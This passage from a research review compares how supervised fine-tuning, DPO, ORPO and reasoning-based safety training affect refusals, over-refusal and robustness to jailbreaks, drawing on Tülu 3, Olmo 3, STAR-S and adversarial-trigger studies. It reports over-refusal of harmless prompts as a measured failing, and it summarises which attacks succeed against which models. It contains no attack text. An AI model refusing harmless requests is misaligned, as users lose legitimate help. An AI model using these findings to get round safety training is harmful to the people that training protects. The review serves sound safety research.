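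The team trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer:

loss = − log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen) / q(chosen) ) / chosen length − log( p(rejected) / q(rejected) ) / rejected length ] )

Suppose training raises the log-probability of a 100-token chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of a 50-token rejected answer by 3. The per-token changes are +0.02 and −0.06, so the margin is only 0.08. Because the margin is so small, the team could set β to 5, when 0.1 is common for ordinary DPO. The loss is 0.51 with β at 5, but it would be 0.69 at 0.1, almost the same as before training.

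The settings mattered at least as much as the algorithm. In trials on an early checkpoint that averaged 55.7 across all benchmarks, ordinary DPO scored 55.2 and the best PPO run 55.5. Length-normalised DPO gave both the best result, 57.3, and the worst, 46.8, depending on β and the number of passes over the data. The result of a comparison between supervised and preference-trained models can easily depend on choices like these.

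The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model got a fixed reward if a program could confirm that its answer was correct, and nothing otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts covered maths and instructions with checkable constraints, and none was about safety.

### Safety fell after the supervised stage

The safety score averages six tests. It measures how often the model refuses harmful requests and, in two of the tests, also how often it answers harmless ones. The table below splits the score by test for the two smaller models.

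| Test | 8B: supervised | 8B: after DPO | 8B: final | 70B: supervised | 70B: after DPO | 70B: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Do Anything Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
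| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| Average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

In this recipe, the supervised checkpoint, trained on examples alone, had the best average at both sizes. It also resisted jailbreaks best, and the score on Do Anything Now, a set of 300 jailbreak prompts, dropped greatly after preference training. The 405B model changed less, from 87.7 after supervised training to 85.5 after DPO and 86.7 at the end.

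The most likely reason is that harmlessness was not among the four qualities GPT-4o was asked to rate, so a preference pair could easily reward a helpful answer to a request that the supervised model would have refused. Bai and colleagues had already found that RLHF for helpfulness alone leaves a model easy to red-team. DPO did improve the qualities that were rated, since the 8B model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 12.4% to 33.5%.

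Part of the drop may also come from the models becoming less overcautious. XSTest is the only test where both models improved after DPO, and more than half of its prompts are harmless. On harmful prompts, the tests count only refusals as correct, so a model loses points even if it engages with the prompt without giving dangerous information. This probably doesn't account for a fall of 25 points.

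The drop was also smallest on WildGuardTest, which comes from the same project as some of the training data. The team removed training prompts that overlapped with the tests, but prompts from one source still tend to be similar. The two largest drops were on tests from other sources. With only six tests, this pattern could be chance, but it is consistent with refusals weakening first on unfamiliar attacks.

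### Olmo 3

A year later, the same institute released Olmo 3 along with its pretraining data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of assistant built on the model. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning first.

| | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | 939,344 | 2,268,468 |
| From safety datasets | 110,983 (11.8%) | 89,642 (4.0%) |
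| Main source of safety answers | GPT-4o and other leading models | DeepSeek R1, with reasoning |
| Preference pairs | 271,409 (8B) | 200,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | About 30,000 prompts on maths and checkable instructions | 104,869 prompts on maths, code, instructions and general chat |

The safety prompts are largely the same as in Tülu 3. Their share of the data fell by two thirds, mainly because the reasoning data for maths and code grew so much. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, wrote both the reasoning and the answer for each safety prompt.

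The safety data also helped with general instruction following. In an early experiment, the team started from 100,000 reasoning examples and added one category of data at a time. Adding the safety examples raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 19.0% to 33.0% but lowered its score on a coding test from 35.4 to 31.7. Safety examples are also conversations, and a model trained only on reasoning problems had probably seen few conversations.

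Ettinger and colleagues also found that, after the supervised stage, further fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen 3 32B made their model worse. The same text helped when they used it as the chosen answer in a preference pair, with an answer from a much weaker model as the rejected one. They argue that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either one. On this view, preference training can keep improving a model after imitating good demonstrations no longer helps.

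| Model | Safety after supervised stage | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (longer reinforcement learning) | – | – | 83.6 |

Here safety rose at every stage, the opposite of what happened in Tülu 3. The two projects used different base models and test settings, so we can compare the direction of change but not the safety levels. About 6% of the DPO prompts came from safety datasets. The preference pairs reflect a difference in general ability between two models rather than a judgement about harm, and the gains from DPO were small.

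The jump to 83.6 is harder to explain. Olmo 3.1 is the same 32B model after 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 750, and the training prompts had no safety category. Ettinger and colleagues say the longer run left most benchmarks outside maths, reasoning and instruction-following largely unchanged, but their table shows safety rising by almost 15 points. Some safety prompts may have got in through the chat data, part of which came from Tülu 3's supervised mixture. Or a model that gets better at reasoning and following instructions may also get better at identifying what a request is for. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

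Other researchers now use the Olmo 3 recipe as a standard starting point. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies how text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's behaviour. It copies Olmo 3's supervised stage, with 2.1 million examples, and its DPO stage, with 150,000 preference pairs, but leaves out the reinforcement learning.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026) instead adds multilingual safety training to existing Olmo 3 checkpoints. The model samples several answers to each safety prompt, and a system instruction forces one extra refusal. The researchers mix in general instructions from Olmo 3's data because otherwise the short requests in their safety data would be paired almost entirely with refusals. They also remove any general example whose answer opens with a refusal. Xue and colleagues studied this problem of unbalanced data, and developers now plan for it when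 they build the dataset.

### From a written rule to a decision

A refusal without an explanation doesn't show the model which part of the prompt was harmful, which is one reason models also learn to refuse harmless requests. Several groups have therefore included the reasons for refusing in the training text.

OpenAI did this for its o-series reasoning models with a method called deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues described in 2024. They started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. They put the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety policy into the prompt, and the model wrote reasoning that referred to the policy, then an answer. A judge model, which was also given the policy, filtered out poor examples. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on both the reasoning and the answer.

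This is context distillation, as in SelfAlign and Llama 2, but those methods trained only on the final answer. Here the model also learns to recall the rule and apply it to the case. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the judge scored new answers against the policy. The researchers hid the reasoning from the judge so that the model would not learn to write reasoning just to get a higher score.

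To measure each stage's effect, the researchers trained models with safety data in the supervised stage only, in reinforcement learning only, in both, or in neither. On disallowed requests and jailbreaks, the models with safety data in only one stage performed between the model with none and the model with it in both. Supervised training on reasoning therefore improved the results by itself, and reinforcement learning improved them further.

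### STAR-S: a model that writes its own safety reasoning

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, tried to get further with supervised training alone. They worked with two open models that already reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-14B. Their rules consist of five safety rules based on OpenAI's and five general ones about being helpful and informative. Each round of training has these steps:

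1. The model answers 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and 1,000 ordinary ones with the rules in view. For many of the safety prompts, its reasoning has to continue from a flawed opening, taken from what the original model wrote without the rules.
2. If the model still fails to refuse a harmful prompt, it tries again with a hint that the request is harmful and the reasoning so far may be wrong.
3. A safety classifier discards harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.
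4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on what remains, without computing any loss on the flawed openings.

The fine-tuned model then writes the data for the next round. The main results come from the second round.

The table gives the average share of safe answers on six sets of jailbreaks, and the share of harmless requests refused on OKTest and XSTest. Two averages printed in the paper don't match the scores they summarise, so the table uses recalculated averages. "Supervised training on rule-guided reasoning" is essentially the supervised half of deliberative alignment, without the flawed openings, hints or repeated rounds.

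| Method | DeepSeek: safe under attack | DeepSeek: over-refusal | Qwen3: safe under attack | Qwen3: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.9% | 12.9% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 84.4% | 12.9% | 83.8% | 14.8% |
| Supervised training on rule-guided reasoning | 81.1% | 11.6% | 87.4% | 14.0% |
| STAR-1 (1,000 examples from DeepSeek R1) | 56.6% | 15.0% | 62.5% | 15.9% |
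| RealSafe-R1 | 84.2% | 21.7% | 86.2% | 23.3% |
| STAR-S | 93.6% | 11.6% | 95.8% | 14.1% |

Plain supervised training gave about the same protection as keeping the rules in the prompt, so the models had absorbed the rules fairly well. STAR-S then cut the remaining failures by roughly two thirds. Plain supervised training already gave safe answers to more than 99% of direct harmful requests, so a test made up only of those requests would not have revealed the difference between the methods.

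STAR-S also did slightly better than training on reasoning from much stronger models. With the same rules and prompts, training on data from three large open models gave averages between 87.2% and 92.9%. The gap between the best and worst teacher models was 5.6 points for the DeepSeek model, so "supervised safety training" can mean training on data of quite different quality.

These results are good evidence that training on examples alone can make a model resist attacks that would otherwise succeed. They are weaker evidence about training from a base model, because both models had already learned to reason and to behave as assistants. A safety classifier also screened the training data, so the data still depended on judgements of individual answers, though not on comparisons between them.

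### Reasoning added to ordinary safety examples

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, started from base models and designed their experiment to separate the effect of reasoning from that of the safety examples. They used 16,000 Alpaca instructions and 4,000 safety examples. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a rationale leading from the prompt to its existing answer. For a harmful prompt, the rationale identifies the harm and explains why the model should refuse. For a harmless one, it explains why the request is safe and how to reach the answer.

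They then fine-tuned four base models on each version of the data and tested them on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests rewritten in 20 ways, including other languages, slang, persuasion and encodings. The table gives the average attack success rate.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.3% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
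| Alpaca only | 39.7% | 32.0% | 33.6% | 41.0% |
| Alpaca only, with reasoning | 28.5% | 24.0% | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| With safety examples | 26.0% | 11.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| With safety examples and reasoning | 7.6% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety examples, then DPO | 9.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Safety examples and reasoning, then Alignment-Weighted DPO | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

Reasoning lowered the attack success rate for every model, most where plain safety examples had worked badly. Mistral's rate fell from 30.2% to 6.6% with the same prompts and final answers. Even the models trained without safety examples improved, perhaps because the rationales for ordinary requests had taught them to check whether a request is safe.

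The results are less even than the averages suggest. For Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning cut the success rate of attacks in other languages from 15.6% to 5.0%, but raised the rate for encoded requests from 0.1% to 6.0%. The base model had complied with only 0.3% of encoded requests, probably because it couldn't read them, and step-by-step reasoning may help a model decode them. This explanation is only a guess, and the other three models showed no clear rise. Still, low success rates on encoded requests can reflect limited ability rather than caution, and they lower the averages for all the models.

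DPO lowered the rates further. For ordinary DPO, the researchers started from the model trained on plain safety examples and added a public set of preferences, which were about safety, unlike Tülu 3's ratings. The model therefore also saw more safety data. For three of the four models, this worked better than adding reasoning.

Alignment-Weighted DPO deals with cases where the reasoning and the answer disagree. In about 15% of the failures of the reasoning-trained model, either sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning led to a safe one. Hu and colleagues had the model write five answers per prompt, and GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of the reasoning, the final answer and the whole text from 0 to 1. They formed pairs whose overall scores differed by more than 0.5, and calculated a separate DPO loss for each part:

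loss = w × DPO loss on the reasoning + (1 − w) × DPO loss on the answer

The weight w is the reasoning's share of the total difference in harm. If the rejected text's reasoning is 0.2 more harmful than the chosen text's, and its answer is 0.8 more harmful, then w is 0.2 and most of the correction goes to the answer. In a comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with the same data, this weighting beat standard DPO on both safety and MMLU. The table can't show this because its two methods started from different models and used different preference data.

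The researchers think this happens because ordinary safety training teaches models to recognise harmful requests without any deep reasoning. To test this, they switched off the attention heads (parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another) that seemed most important for reasoning. Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 41% to 24%, while its rate of safe answers stayed at almost 100%.

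The test has two weaknesses. The harmful prompts were direct requests, which a model can often identify from single words, so the test doesn't show what happens under attack. The researchers also picked the heads from the first 11 layers, where their measure of reasoning was close to chance, so those heads may do something more basic than reasoning. The fine-tuning results support their method better than this experiment does.

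### What the reasoning costs

Reasoning about safety before answering makes responses longer. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the model reasons for several hundred words about what a disguised request is asking for, then refuses in nine words. Longer responses also make training take more compute. Olmo 3 Think's answers during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens, mostly on problems unrelated to safety, and the 32B model needed 20 machines to generate them and 8 to train on them. Safety reasoning adds little compute for a model that already reasons about everything, but it could account for most of the compute in a reply from an assistant that otherwise answers directly.

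Written reasoning also adds text that can contain mistakes or harmful content. A model may work through something harmful in its reasoning before refusing in its answer, which matters if users can read the reasoning.

The effect on over-refusal depends on the model and the data. After STAR-S training, the DeepSeek model refused slightly fewer harmless requests, but Qwen3's rate more than doubled, from 6.0% to 14.1%. Plain supervised training on rule-guided reasoning had the same effect, so the rise came from the safety training in general and not from the self-taught rounds. When Wu and colleagues removed the five general rules, over-refusal rose to 15.9% for DeepSeek and 18.7% for Qwen3, with almost no change in safety. RealSafe-R1, whose prompts tell the model to refuse explicitly whenever it detects a risk, had the highest over-refusal of the reasoning methods in the table.

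Hu and colleagues measured usefulness with MMLU, which contains few questions that a cautious model would decline. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 60.5% with plain safety examples to 58.9% with reasoning and 58.3% after Alignment-Weighted DPO. The DPO prompts were all adversarial and harmful, so that step could plausibly have increased over-refusal, which MMLU would not detect.

### Attacks unlike the training data

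A model can score well on jailbreak tests because it trained on similar jailbreaks. One of the six jailbreak sets in the STAR-S tests comes from WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training prompts. Without that set, STAR-S averages 92.9% for DeepSeek and 95.3% for Qwen3, compared with 79.5% and 85.6% for plain supervised training. Its advantage is slightly larger than when all six sets are included. The largest part of that advantage comes from CodeChameleon, a set of disguised requests, where STAR-S scored 90% and 95% and plain supervised training scored 61% and 66%.

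STAR-S also raised Qwen3's safety score on Agent-SafetyBench, which tests models that use tools, from 41.6% to 71.0%, although the training contained only single questions and answers. The model still failed more than a quarter of the cases.

Hu and colleagues' supervised models faced an even harder test in one respect, because their 4,000 safety examples were not written as jailbreaks and the 20 rewritings were mostly new to them. The researchers also tried an attack intended to make the model skip its reasoning, and report that the final model stayed safe. If so, the training had changed the answers as well as the reasoning before them. General reasoning skill was not enough, since two versions of Phi-4-Reasoning, strong open models from Microsoft, did much worse on the same safety tests than the models trained on reasoning about harm.

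All of these attacks were fixed in advance. An attacker who can study a particular model and adjust to its answers is harder to defend against, and a high score on a fixed set is little evidence of how well the model would resist such an attacker.

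## Are models trained only on examples easier to attack than preference-trained models?

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested 13 open chat models against attacks that add optimised text to a harmful request. They produced each text by running an automatic search on a copy of a particular model. They mainly wanted to know whether text optimised on one model would also work on others, and it usually didn't. They also found that the models made safe by examples alone were much easier to attack than the preference-trained models.

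### The two groups and the measure

Developers had trained six of the 13 models for safety with RLHF or DPO: two sizes of Llama 2-Chat, two sizes of Gemma and two versions of Starling. The other seven, which include Vicuna and Koala, had no preference training for safety. To test what examples alone can do, Meade and colleagues also trained models of their own. Three of these started from the Llama 2 7B base model and differed in their demonstrations:

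- The imitation model learned from Llama 2-Chat 7B's answers to prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots.
- Saferpaca learned from Bianchi and colleagues' data, with 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 2,000 safety examples.
- SelfAlign-7B learned from answers that a base model wrote using SelfAlign's principles.

The researchers used Llama-Guard, a language model that labels answers as harmful or harmless, to judge the responses to attacks. They also labelled 256 responses themselves, and their agreement with Llama-Guard was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Earlier work often just searched each answer for refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack, even if it was nonsense.

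Some models give harmful answers without any attack, so the researchers reported the change that the added text made:

rise = attack success rate with the added text − share of harmful answers without it

The researchers counted any drop in the rate of harmful answers as a rise of zero. If a model gives harmful answers to 8% of plain requests and to 60% with the added text, the rise is 52 points. If the text confuses the model and the rate drops from 8% to 4%, the rise is zero. For each model, the researchers optimised three texts on the same 25 requests, for up to 24 hours each, and averaged the results. One request therefore changes the rate for each text by 4 points.

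### Refusing plain requests but failing under attack

Several example-trained models refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained ones. The figures in the table come from *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper. The table gives the average share of harmful answers on five sets of plain requests, and the last column gives the rise after 100 steps of optimisation.

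| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers to plain requests | Rise under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Examples and preferences | 0% | 0 points |
| Starling-7B-beta | Includes preferences | 1.0% | 0 points |
| Imitation model | Llama 2-Chat's answers | 0.2% | 40 points or more |
| Saferpaca | Bianchi and colleagues' examples | 2.1% | 40 points or more |
| SelfAlign-7B | SelfAlign's examples | 4.8% | 40 points or more |
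| Vicuna 7B | A larger assistant's answers | 12.0% | 40 points or more |

A 40-point rise means harmful answers to ten more of the 25 requests. A developer who tested only plain requests would have ranked the imitation model above Starling-7B-beta and missed the difference between them under attack.

The preference-trained models mostly resisted the attack when the search ran for longer, although the results varied a lot between runs. For Llama 2-Chat 13B, the attack's success rate rose by an average of 4 points. Two of the three texts produced no harmful answers, even after 24 hours of searching.

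The same split appeared when the attack text was optimised on other models. Meade and colleagues tried text from 21 sources, each a single model or a small group of models, and reported the source that worked best against each target. Even the best source had almost no effect on Llama 2-Chat 7B or Starling-7B-beta, but Koala and Saferpaca were often vulnerable. Someone could therefore attack Koala or Saferpaca without a copy of the model.

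Attacks that succeeded on example-trained models also worked on requests that weren't used to find them. For all four models the researchers examined most closely, the added text had a larger effect on 25 new requests of the same kind than on the original 25. It also worked on requests for hateful statements and controversial arguments, though less well on the questions in Q-Harm.

LIMA's demonstrations did little for safety even without an attack. After fine-tuning on them, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 63% of plain requests. The rise in harmful answers under attack is a poor measure of how easy such a model is to attack, because the rate is already high. On plain requests from AdvBench, which supplied the 25 attacked requests, it was 76%, so no attack could have raised it by more than 24 points.

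### What the imitation model inherited

The imitation model is the most informative case because it is so similar to its teacher. Both started from the same base model, and the imitation model was trained with Llama 2-Chat's chat format and system prompt, which tells the model not to give harmful answers. Across more than 400 plain requests, it gave one harmful answer and its teacher gave none. Yet within 100 steps of optimisation, the attack's success rate against the imitation model had risen by at least 40 points, while the rate against its teacher had not risen.

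Copying a preference-trained model's answers therefore passed on its refusals but not its robustness. A different set of examples might still pass on robustness. ShareGPT's prompts come from people's ordinary use of chatbots, so the imitation model presumably saw few attacks and had little chance to learn how Llama 2-Chat responds to them. Meta, by contrast, trained Llama 2-Chat on adversarial prompts at several stages. A fairer test of imitation would have Llama 2-Chat answer thousands of attacks and then train the imitation model on the refusals. STAR-S, whose training data included jailbreaks, suggests that such examples can help, at least against attacks written in advance.

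### A different method, or more work on safety?

Llama 2-Chat and Saferpaca differ in much more than the loss function. Saferpaca's safety examples were nearly all answers to plain requests, while Meta also used more than a million comparisons and data from its red-teaming exercises. Meade and colleagues acknowledge that several of the preference-trained models they tested had undergone extensive human red-teaming. The comparison therefore partly reflects how much safety work went into each model.

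In *HarmBench*, a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) also attribute robustness to several factors. They write that RLHF and DPO can make models much safer and more robust when combined with safety datasets and manual red-teaming. They add that a model's training data, architecture, system prompt and size may also affect robustness.

In Meade and colleagues' study, the system prompts for Llama 2-Chat and Starling included instructions to answer safely, while Vicuna's included only instructions to be helpful, detailed and polite. But this difference can't explain the whole gap in resistance to attacks. Gemma resisted attack text optimised on other models without any system prompt, and Saferpaca failed even though it had learned its refusals under Llama 2-Chat's prompt.

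Chance also affects comparisons between single models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models (1 billion parameters each) the same safety training, a supervised stage followed by DPO. The models came from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two separate safety-training runs per pretrained model. Those two runs differed only in the order of the training examples.

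The models still differed in how often jailbreaks worked on them. The choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety training examples for the remaining 19%. These estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 70%. They are also shares of the variation among these 150 models, so we can't use them to judge whether luck could produce a gap of 40 points. I doubt it could produce one that large in several models at once. But we can infer very little about training methods from a small difference between, say, one Gemma model and one Vicuna model.

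The pretraining run influenced which jailbreaks worked even more strongly. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates and found the most effective one for each model. When two models came from separate rounds of safety training on the same base model, they shared the same most effective template in 67% of pairs. That fell to 27% when their base models came from different pretraining runs on the same data. A test that uses one fixed attack can therefore make one of two equally vulnerable models look safer.

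Meade and colleagues' study reduces these problems in two ways. They optimised new attack text for each model, so a model couldn't pass merely because a fixed attack happened not to suit it. And Llama 2-Chat 7B, Saferpaca, SelfAlign-7B and the imitation model all come from a single pretraining run, so differences in pretraining can't explain the gap between them, though differences in the amount and content of safety training still could.

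### A matched pair with no gap

To isolate the effect of the training method, researchers need two models that were otherwise trained the same way. Meade and colleagues included one such pair in the final version of their paper. They trained Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a small base model, on HH-RLHF, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO. The attacks succeeded against the DPO model as quickly as against the models trained on examples, and the average rise was similar for both versions of Sheared-LLaMA.

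The researchers suggest that the model may have been too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work well. They didn't test this explanation, for instance by training a larger pair of models or using more data. They say that data and scale could matter as well as preference training, and that their experiments support a conclusion only about the weakness of the example-trained models.

Other evidence on size is mixed. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 with optimised text. The attack succeeded on 99% of requests to the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 81% with 3 billion and 73% with 7 billion. But *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) found almost no relationship between size and average attack success among 59 models with up to 5 billion parameters. Neither study tested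 whether DPO needs a larger model to make refusals robust.

The choice of dataset is another possible reason. Many safe answers in HH-RLHF are evasive, and training on them may not produce robust refusals with either method.

The study's only comparison with the same starting model and dataset therefore does not support the idea that preference training itself makes the difference. But one small pair is too little to refute the idea, and larger matched comparisons provide a better test.

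### Preference-trained models that failed

Meade and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that attack text optimised on open models also worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo, even though OpenAI had trained it with RLHF. The same kind of text had little effect on GPT-4. The researchers put limited weight on both results because OpenAI doesn't disclose its system prompts or filters and may have patched its models against known attacks. Still, the GPT-3.5-Turbo result clearly shows that preference training doesn't always protect a model from this type of attack.

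Llama 2-Chat 7B also did worse in another test. To check their code, Meade and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment, using its original, less varied requests and its phrase-based measure. They again optimised three texts per model. The table gives the average attack success rate, then the rate for the best text.

| Model | Requests used in the search | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 50% (best 85%) | 38% (best 60%) |
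| Vicuna 7B | 88% (best 96%) | 76% (best 93%) |

Vicuna was still easier to attack than Llama 2-Chat. But Llama 2-Chat looks fairly vulnerable in this table, whereas it seemed almost immune in the main experiment. Part of the difference probably comes from the measure, which counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The requests may also have made the attack easier, since 25 of those in the full AdvBench collection mention bombs.

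Mazeika and colleagues found that phrase-based attack success rates can shift by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the model writes before the judge sees its answer. They fixed the answer length at 512 tokens for HarmBench. Meade and colleagues stopped at 64, which is another reason not to compare their percentages with those from other papers.

### Do newer models show the same gap?

The 13 models date from 2023 and early 2024. Tülu 3 is somewhat newer, and its public checkpoints let anyone attack both the supervised model and its preference-trained successors. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and three types of attack. The first adds automatically optimised text to the request, the second has another model rewrite the request after each failure, and the third disguises the request in a standard way. Each attack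 had ten tries per request and succeeded if any try produced a harmful answer.

| Tülu 3 8B | Optimised text | Rewritten requests | Stock disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The model trained on examples alone resisted all three attacks best, the opposite of what Meade and colleagues' grouping would predict. To succeed on half of the requests with stock disguises, an attacker needed about half as much computation against the final model as against the examples-only model. A second benchmark ranked the models in nearly the same order.

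Lambert and colleagues had reported that Tülu 3's safety scores fell after the supervised stage, but their tests used fixed prompts. These results extend the finding to attackers who can keep trying. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO overfits to preference data containing few attacks, and that the all-or-nothing rewards in the last stage may weaken careful refusals. They didn't test either explanation. A simpler explanation is that the ratings used to build the DPO data didn't cover harmlessness.

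Tülu 3's supervised stage also used many adversarial safety examples, and far more safety examples overall than Saferpaca's. This data may have made the model more robust than the example-trained models in the earlier study, but the two studies' attacks were too different to tell. Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped optimising after ten steps, while Meade and colleagues averaged about 1,730. A longer search might well have broken the supervised Tülu 3 more often.

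Small models show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues found that, among their 59 models, those with only supervised fine-tuning were usually 10% to 40% more robust than versions with an added DPO stage. The table shows the attack success rates of three such models before and after DPO. The last column averages the results across 11 types of attack and plain requests.

| Model | Plain requests | Optimised text | Average |
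|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B | 19% → 46% | 13% → 50% | 42% → 61% |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | 61% → 60% | 67% → 66% | 53% → 63% |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | 41% → 51% | 69% → 73% | 56% → 63% |

Across the three pairs, the DPO version did worse in 30 of 36 comparisons. For MiniCPM, though, most of the change came from DPO making the model more likely to answer harmful requests of any kind. The optimised text had almost no additional effect, raising the DPO version's rate of harmful answers from 46% to 50%. Meade and colleagues' measure subtracts the rate on plain requests, so the rise would be only about 4 points, against zero for the supervised version. For the two Danube models, the rise would be the same after DPO or slightly smaller. Whether DPO made these models less robust therefore depends on whether the measure subtracts the rate on plain requests.

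Preference methods can also differ in how vulnerable they leave a model to attack. When Vennemeyer and colleagues further fine-tuned an existing assistant, supervised fine-tuning and DPO both increased its vulnerability much more than ORPO did.

Reinforcement learning aimed at safety gave mixed results on a newer model, Qwen3 4B. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the standard version with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, which had this extra training. The success rate of rewritten requests fell from 98% to 75%, and that of stock disguises fell from 86% to 83%. But the rate for optimised text, which Llama 2-Chat and Starling had resisted well, rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers think the extra training covered attacks in ordinary language and didn't prepare the model for optimised text, which often looks like nonsense. That could explain why the training didn't help against optimised text, but not why it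 made the model more vulnerable to it.

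## What does preference training add when the starting model is the same?

If two copies of one base model get different safety training, pretraining can't explain any difference between them. But going from supervised fine-tuning to preference training usually changes the loss, the use of rejected answers, and who writes the training text all at once. Any of these could make refusals more robust, and few experiments change only one. Meade and colleagues trained a small pair of 1.3-billion-parameter models that differed in both the loss and the use of rejected answers, and found no gap between them under attack.

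### Three base models, three kinds of training

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, made a similar comparison with larger models. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways:

- Plain supervised fine-tuning used the data that Hu and colleagues had assembled, with 16,000 Alpaca instructions and 4,000 safety examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers about harmful topics.
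- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning used the same prompts, with a rationale from GPT-4o before each answer.
- ORPO used preference pairs from BeaverTails.

The researchers trained all the models with the same learning rate and batch size, making three passes over each model's data. They used Llama-Guard to judge the models' answers to 2,000 attacks from WildJailbreak and to 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, most of them also attacks. To measure over-refusal, they searched the answers to XSTest's 250 harmless prompts for refusal phrases.

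| Model | Training | WildJailbreak: harmful answers | StrongREJECT: harmful answers | XSTest: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (base model) | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | Supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Supervised, with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None (base model) | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
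| | Supervised, with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None (base model) | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | Supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Supervised, with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success rate in all six comparisons, although its lead over reasoning on StrongREJECT for Qwen3 is small enough to be due to chance. It also refused fewer harmless prompts than plain supervised fine-tuning, so it wasn't safer merely because it refused more prompts of every kind. Of the experiments with a shared starting model, this one gives the clearest evidence for preference training.

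The paper describes the training data as matched, but ORPO needs preference pairs, so the researchers trained on 11,179 prompts from the original BeaverTails data. The ORPO models therefore saw almost three times as many safety prompts as the supervised models, and apparently none of the Alpaca instructions. The extra safety data could explain some of the lower attack success. It is less likely to explain the lower over-refusal, since adding safety examples usually increases over-refusal.

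Another possibility is that the ORPO models had become less capable. Llama-Guard doesn't count a useless answer as harmful, and a search for refusal phrases doesn't count it as a refusal, so a model that writes poor answers can score well on both measures. On 200 MMLU questions, Llama scored 28.5% after ORPO and 35.5% after plain supervised fine-tuning, where guessing would give 25%. Gemma scored about 45% and 53%. With so few questions, either gap could be due to chance, but both models scored lower after ORPO.

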